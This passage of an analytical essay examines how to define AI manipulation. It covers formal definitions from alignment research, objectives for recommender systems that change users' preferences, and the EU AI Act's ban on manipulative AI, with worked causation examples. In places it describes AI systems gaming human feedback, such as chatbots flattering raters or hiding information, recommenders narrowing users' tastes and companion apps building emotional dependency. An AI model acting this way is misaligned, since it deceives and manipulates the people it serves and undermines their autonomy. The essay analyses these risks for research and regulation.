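This definition does not require harm. A program that orders mathematics exercises has an incentive to change what students believe, and its users may not know how it works, but that is hardly a reason to object to it. The definition also excludes influence that no incentive explains, such as the drift in the simulation or the manipulative phrases that a language model copies from its training data.

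A group at DeepMind had proposed conditions for language models that don't mention intent. According to Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, a model's communication is manipulative if a person registers it and responds in a way that benefits the model, for any of three reasons:

- it bypassed the person's rational deliberation
- the person adopted a faulty mental state
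- the person was under pressure, facing a cost from the model for not complying

A benefit here means a better score on the model's training objective. Requiring a benefit separates manipulation from error, and designers can check for one without examining the model's internal states. But Kenton and colleagues admit that the definition may be too broad. It covers graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking, and perhaps jokes and stories that briefly mislead people for fun. It also doesn't require the influence to be covert or harmful.

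The conditions were written for systems that communicate in language, and they are hard to extend to a video feed. The condition that the influence benefits the system excludes very little, because every extra click benefits a system trained to get clicks. A user can develop a taste for videos about feuds without being pressured, and may have thought about every choice. Whether that taste is a faulty mental state depends on a standard for judging tastes, which is missing.

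### Which version of the person to satisfy

The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues looks for such a standard. It represents a person's tastes, beliefs and moods as a state that can change, with a different way of scoring the system's actions in each state. A system influences the person if their states develop differently from how they would have if it had done nothing. The paper then compares eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose scores count:

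| Objective | Scores that count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at each moment | Rewards converting Bob |
| Final | The person's at the end | Rewards any change that leaves the person satisfied |
| Initial | The person's at the start | Can lock in early tastes |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had if the system did nothing | Gives up on improving on that course |
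| Constrained | The person's at each moment, with no departure from the natural course | May allow almost nothing |
| Myopic | The person's at the next step only | Can reward clickbait |
| Privileged | Those of one state that someone has picked as correct | Someone has to pick it |
| Unambiguous benefit | Those of every possible state, none of which may do worse than if the system did nothing | May allow only doing nothing |

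Chatbot training often resembles the final objective, because people rate a reply after reading it. A chatbot can then score well by flattering the raters or hiding information from them, which may help explain sycophancy.

Judging by the natural course doesn't always protect people either. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but left alone he never tries. Judged by the scores he would naturally give, a system does best by pushing him into poetry and keeping him there, but once he is a poet he hates it and rates his life at −10 at every step.

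The last objective would protect both Dereks, since it allows only actions that neither would rate as worse than being left alone. But it would also stop a system from showing Bob anything that he now dislikes and would later love. The paper observes that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence seem desirable. Many people would approve if the system had introduced Bob to opera instead of conspiracy theories, but no formula that uses only Bob's scores can treat the two cases differently.

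### Who controls the change?

Nora Ammann focuses on how a change in values comes about. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, she argues that AI systems should neither change people's values illegitimately nor prevent legitimate change. A system that froze everyone's tastes would prevent legitimate change. In *Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, she describes a change as illegitimate if something significantly impedes the person's ability to direct it and correct its course. This test could distinguish a new interest in opera from a new interest in conspiracy theories without ranking the two. Bob's change would be legitimate if he chose to explore opera and could stop, but not if the system's recommendations kept him from turning back.

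Ammann thinks recommenders already cause illegitimate change. Users play no meaningful part in directing it, and the order of items makes it harder for them to change course. She expects such systems to push people to become simpler and more predictable. For example, an AI assistant might improve its score by narrowing someone's tastes until they always want a burger and fries.

In a comment on the essay, Carroll replies that a system may gain by making people less predictable if their new tastes are easier to satisfy. He thinks most current recommenders optimize only one step ahead, so the narrowing of tastes is usually a side effect rather than something they are trained to cause. He is more worried about systems that plan over many steps. Ammann agrees that today's recommenders optimize only one step ahead, but answers that some of the pressure toward sameness comes from the wider economy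 in which companies use them. Whether the narrowing counts as a side effect depends on whether one considers the recommender alone or that larger system. The user's tastes change in the same way in either case, but the remedy differs. Changing the training objective can remove an incentive, while a side effect may call for showing people different things.

The people who set binding limits on their own use made it harder to change their minds later, and they did so to stay in control. The ability to correct course therefore isn't always a sign of freedom, and Ammann's account has to allow for people who deliberately restrict their future choices.

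Another way to find a standard is to ask people what they want to want. The 2023 paper suggests that a platform could ask, for example, how much time someone would like to spend on it next month, and later ask whether they approve of how they have changed. The second question isn't enough, because Bob would approve of his conversion. The first is also limited, because people can't always foresee what they will come to value.

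A platform could test whether users can change their feeds to match what they want. It would ask them what they would like to be seeing more and less of in three months, then randomly give half of them a control that reliably changes their feed. If 60 percent of users with the control and 35 percent of those without it reached their goals, the ordinary feed would have kept about 25 in 100 users from reaching theirs. This comparison doesn't require anyone to decide which tastes are natural, though the platform may already have shaped the goals users stated.

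## The European Union's ban on manipulative AI

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that manipulate people into seriously harmful decisions. The ban includes a counterfactual test, because it applies only if the system causes people to take a decision that they "would not have otherwise taken". A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Whether a company is fined can therefore depend on what "otherwise" means and how anyone proves it.

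### What the article requires

The ban applies to anyone who puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it. An authority then has to establish four more things. Each mixes facts that an experiment could measure with judgements that it couldn't settle:

| Element | What an experiment could measure | What someone has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| The system uses subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques | Whether people notice them | Which techniques are manipulative |
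| They appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision | What people understand with and without them | What an informed decision requires, and how much impairment is appreciable |
| People take a decision they would not otherwise have taken | Choices with and without the techniques | Which comparison "otherwise" refers to |
| The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | How people fare with and without the decision | What counts as harm, and how much is significant |

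The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) clarify some of these terms. Manipulative techniques typically exploit biases or vulnerabilities in a way that undermines a person's autonomy. No human has to intend the manipulation, because a system can learn it from its training data or by gaming human feedback. But if the manipulation is incidental and the provider took suitable precautions, the Commission does not count it as purposeful. *Recital 29*, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the Act, also covers techniques that people notice but can't resist.

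In the Commission's view, people make an informed decision only if they know their options, the risks and benefits of each, and how the AI system might affect their behaviour. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), a paper on an earlier draft of the law, proposed a similar definition but added that the decision must be free of manipulation. That would make the test circular, because an authority determines whether someone was manipulated partly by checking whether their decision was informed.

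### Otherwise than what?

The article doesn't name a comparison condition, and the European Commission uses at least three. In one passage, the Commission compares people's behavior with what they would do without the manipulative techniques. In another, about deceptive chatbots, it compares their behavior with what they would do without the chatbot or its false content. In a third, it compares manipulated decisions with those people might make if they were fully aware of the influences on them.

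The ban protects people, so suppose the buyers in the supplier example are 100 people instead of a software agent, and the seller's AI system writes the message. As before, 30 of them would choose supplier A after no message, 43 after a plain delivery record and 45 after the full message. Suppose also that 38 would choose A if the message came with an explanation of how the system had designed it to sway them. The full message then adds 15 buyers compared with no message, 2 compared with the plain record and 7 compared with the explained message.

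The plain record is the comparison that best fits the article, because it requires the manipulative technique to cause the changed decision. If the comparison were silence, the seller would be blamed for 13 buyers who responded to an accurate delivery record.

### Lawful persuasion

The Commission excludes lawful persuasion from the ban. A persuader may appeal to emotions as well as reason, but is open about the system's aims, gives relevant and accurate information, and leaves people able to weigh that information for themselves. The Commission also looks at whether both sides benefit, whether people consented to the influence, and whether the system complies with other laws, such as data protection law.

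A system is manipulative, for example, if it secretly reads shoppers' emotions and offers them higher-priced products when they are most likely to buy. A language course can use subliminal techniques without being manipulative if its users know about them and freely agree to them. Ordinary advertising that complies with the law isn't manipulative in itself.

An authority can check much of this from documents and the system's design, without measuring anyone's choices. True but selective information is harder to classify. The Commission's examples of subliminal techniques include misdirection, which means drawing attention to one thing so that people miss another. It also cites a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that accurate information can mislead if a trader presents it in a distorting way. A system that displayed A's delivery record but made its defect record hard to find might therefore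 fall within the ban, even if every figure was correct. A machine that did the prosecutor's job and told the judge exactly how it had chosen its tests would have a much stronger case that its persuasion was lawful.

### Fifteen buyers out of 45

Suppose an authority accepts silence as the comparison, and a randomised trial has established that the message raises the number choosing A from 30 to 45 in 100. One of the 45 then sues the seller. If the message put nobody off, 30 of the 45 would have chosen A anyway and 15 chose it because of the message. The probability that it caused this buyer's choice is

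(45 − 30) / 45 = 33 percent

Courts in Ireland and other common-law countries decide civil claims on what is more likely than not, and many courts in continental Europe require more certainty. The message certainly changed 15 of the 45 buyers' decisions, but each buyer would fail even the common-law test, because the chance that the message changed that buyer's decision is only one in three. A buyer would pass only if the message more than doubled A's share, from 30 in 100 to over 60.

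This probability isn't the persuasion rate, which divides the same 15 people by the 70 who would not have chosen A without the message. The probability of causation divides them by the 45 who did choose A after reading it. The two can point in opposite directions:

| Buyers in 100 who choose A, without and with the message | Persuasion rate | Probability that it caused a given buyer's choice |
|---|---:|---:|
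| 30 and 45 | 21% | 33% |
| 1 and 3 | 2% | 67% |
| 60 and 90 | 75% | 33% |

A feeble message for an unpopular supplier can pass the court's test, while a very powerful one for a popular supplier fails it.

Like the 21 percent persuasion rate, the 33 percent is a minimum. If the message won 23 buyers and drove away 8, it would have caused 23 of the 45 choices, or 51 percent. A buyer could therefore win by proving that the message drove away enough other people, which seems odd.

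Knowing more about the buyer is a better way to improve the estimate. Suppose 40 of the 100 buyers had bought from A before and the other 60 were newcomers. Suppose also that the message raised the number choosing A from 25 to 28 among the old customers and from 5 to 17 among the newcomers. If the message put nobody off A, the probability of causation is 3/28, or 11 percent, for an old customer who chose A and 12/17, or 71 percent, for a newcomer who did. All 17 newcomers who chose A could then win, including the 5 who would have chosen it anyway, while the 3 old customers the message swayed would get nothing.

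The buyer also has to connect the choice to a loss. If one in five orders from A goes badly wrong, compared with one in twenty from its rivals, about three-quarters of the bad orders among buyers who switched to A would not have happened with a rival. This assumes that every switcher who would have had a bad order from a rival also has one from A. If we know nothing else about a buyer whose order from A went wrong, the probability that the message caused the loss is a third of three-quarters, or 25 percent.

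### What an authority has to prove

An authority enforcing the ban doesn't need to identify the 15 buyers. The European Commission asks for a "plausible causal link" between the technique, the distorted behaviour and the harm. The effects need not have happened yet if scientific knowledge and evidence about the system's real-life impact indicate that they are likely. A trial in which the message led 15 more people in 100 to buy would be strong evidence of an effect on behaviour. Proving the effect on a particular buyer is a problem mainly when that buyer seeks compensation under separate liability laws.

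The ban also covers systems whose objective is to distort behaviour, so authorities can rely on evidence of how a system was meant to work.

A court might set a higher standard than the Commission does. In the article, "reasonably likely" applies to the harm, whereas the system has to be "causing" the changed decision. The Commission justifies its looser reading by analogy with consumer law, but its guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle the meaning. The Commission says that because the prohibitions carry the highest fines, authorities should interpret them narrowly.

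Under the consumer law in question, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, an authority asks whether a practice is likely to cause the average consumer to make a decision about a purchase that they would not otherwise have made. The average consumer is reasonably well informed, observant and careful. The Court of Justice ruled in 2024, in *Compass Banca*, that this consumer may still have cognitive biases.

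The test compares two decisions by a consumer whom the court partly imagines, so nobody has to show that a certain percentage of real consumers changed their minds. The Commission does encourage courts to use behavioural evidence when they judge what a typical reaction would be. In the supplier example, the message leaves 85 buyers in 100 unmoved, so on a simple count the typical buyer isn't affected. A judge could still decide that an invented delivery record would be likely to sway a reasonable buyer. If the other 15 had fallen for a claim that no careful person would believe, the judge could find for the seller, however precisely the experiment had measured the effect.

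For the AI Act, the Commission recommends a similar test, based on the average member of the group the system affects. Where a system tailors its messages to each person, authorities may instead look at specific individuals. If everyone receives a different message, no single message can be tested on thousands of people. A researcher could still randomly switch the tailoring on and off, which would measure the effect of the system as a whole but not of any particular message.

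### Enforcement since August 2026

Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported that enforcement of the bans on manipulation and other practices would begin on 2 August 2026. The Commission's AI Office, national authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor share responsibility for enforcement.

In July 2026, the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The amendment did not change the wording of the manipulation ban, but it added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. These bans took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

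The amendment also makes the AI Office, with some exceptions, the only supervisor of AI systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, as the makers of the leading chatbots do, and of AI systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. A seller who uses another company's chatbot to write sales messages would normally answer to a national authority.

The AI Office can inspect a company's premises, order it to give access to its systems and explain them, and make it keep its data. It can also appoint outside experts. These powers could help prove manipulation. Experts with access to a chatbot could rerun conversations with and without a suspected technique, and internal documents could show what the company wanted the technique to achieve.

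### Is the harm threshold too high?

Because the ban requires significant harm, it leaves out a good deal of manipulation. The European Commission gives the example of a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking. The chatbot falls outside the ban because users' discomfort is temporary and their health improves. Anyone who thinks manipulation wrongs people whatever its outcome will find the harm requirement unsatisfactory.

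Small harms to many people are another difficulty. Suppose a shopping assistant manipulates ten million people into overpaying by €5 each. The total loss is €50 million, and the Commission treats the number of people affected as relevant. But it also says the effect on individuals must always be material and significant, and a €5 loss hardly meets that standard.

One reply is that other laws cover many of these cases. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive does not require significant harm, so an authority could use it against the shopping assistant. The EU's Digital Services Act bans online platforms from using dark patterns, designs that mislead or pressure users. Reserving the largest fines for serious harm is also reasonable.

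This reply is convincing for shopping but weaker for politics. The chatbot that quietly argued against basic income for eight weeks wasn't selling anything, and its tiny effect on opinion would be hard to call significant harm to anyone. The EU has separate rules for political advertising, but they mainly cover transparency and ad targeting.

### Influence over months

Krook (2025) argues in *Manipulation and the AI Act* that the Act is unlikely to prevent harm from long relationships with chatbots. A chatbot could reinforce someone's despair over weeks, months or years, through conversations that each seem insignificant. Krook adds that telling users they are talking to a machine doesn't stop them from becoming attached to it, and may even deepen their trust.

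The ban can probably cover slow influence in principle, although its reference to "a decision" seems to suit a single purchase better than a slow decline. Recital 29 expressly includes harms that build up over time, as Krook acknowledges. The Commission also interprets a decision broadly enough to include behaviour, and counts interference with how people form opinions and beliefs. One of its examples is a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and may contribute to suicidal behaviour.

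It is hard to prove that manipulation caused a particular harm. The Commission excludes harm from outside causes that a provider could not reasonably foresee or control, and a lonely person may become more depressed for many reasons. Suppose 30 in 1,000 users of a companion app develop a serious dependency within a year, and 20 in 1,000 would have done so if the app didn't use emotional pressure. If the pressure didn't prevent dependency in anyone, the probability that it caused any one dependent user's dependency is 33 percent. Reliably detecting the difference would take about 3,800 users exposed to the pressure and 3,800 not exposed to it, followed for a year.

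A large company has enough users for such a trial. Adding emotional pressure to an app to see whether people become dependent would be unethical, but if the app already uses it, the company could remove it for a random half of users and compare the two groups.
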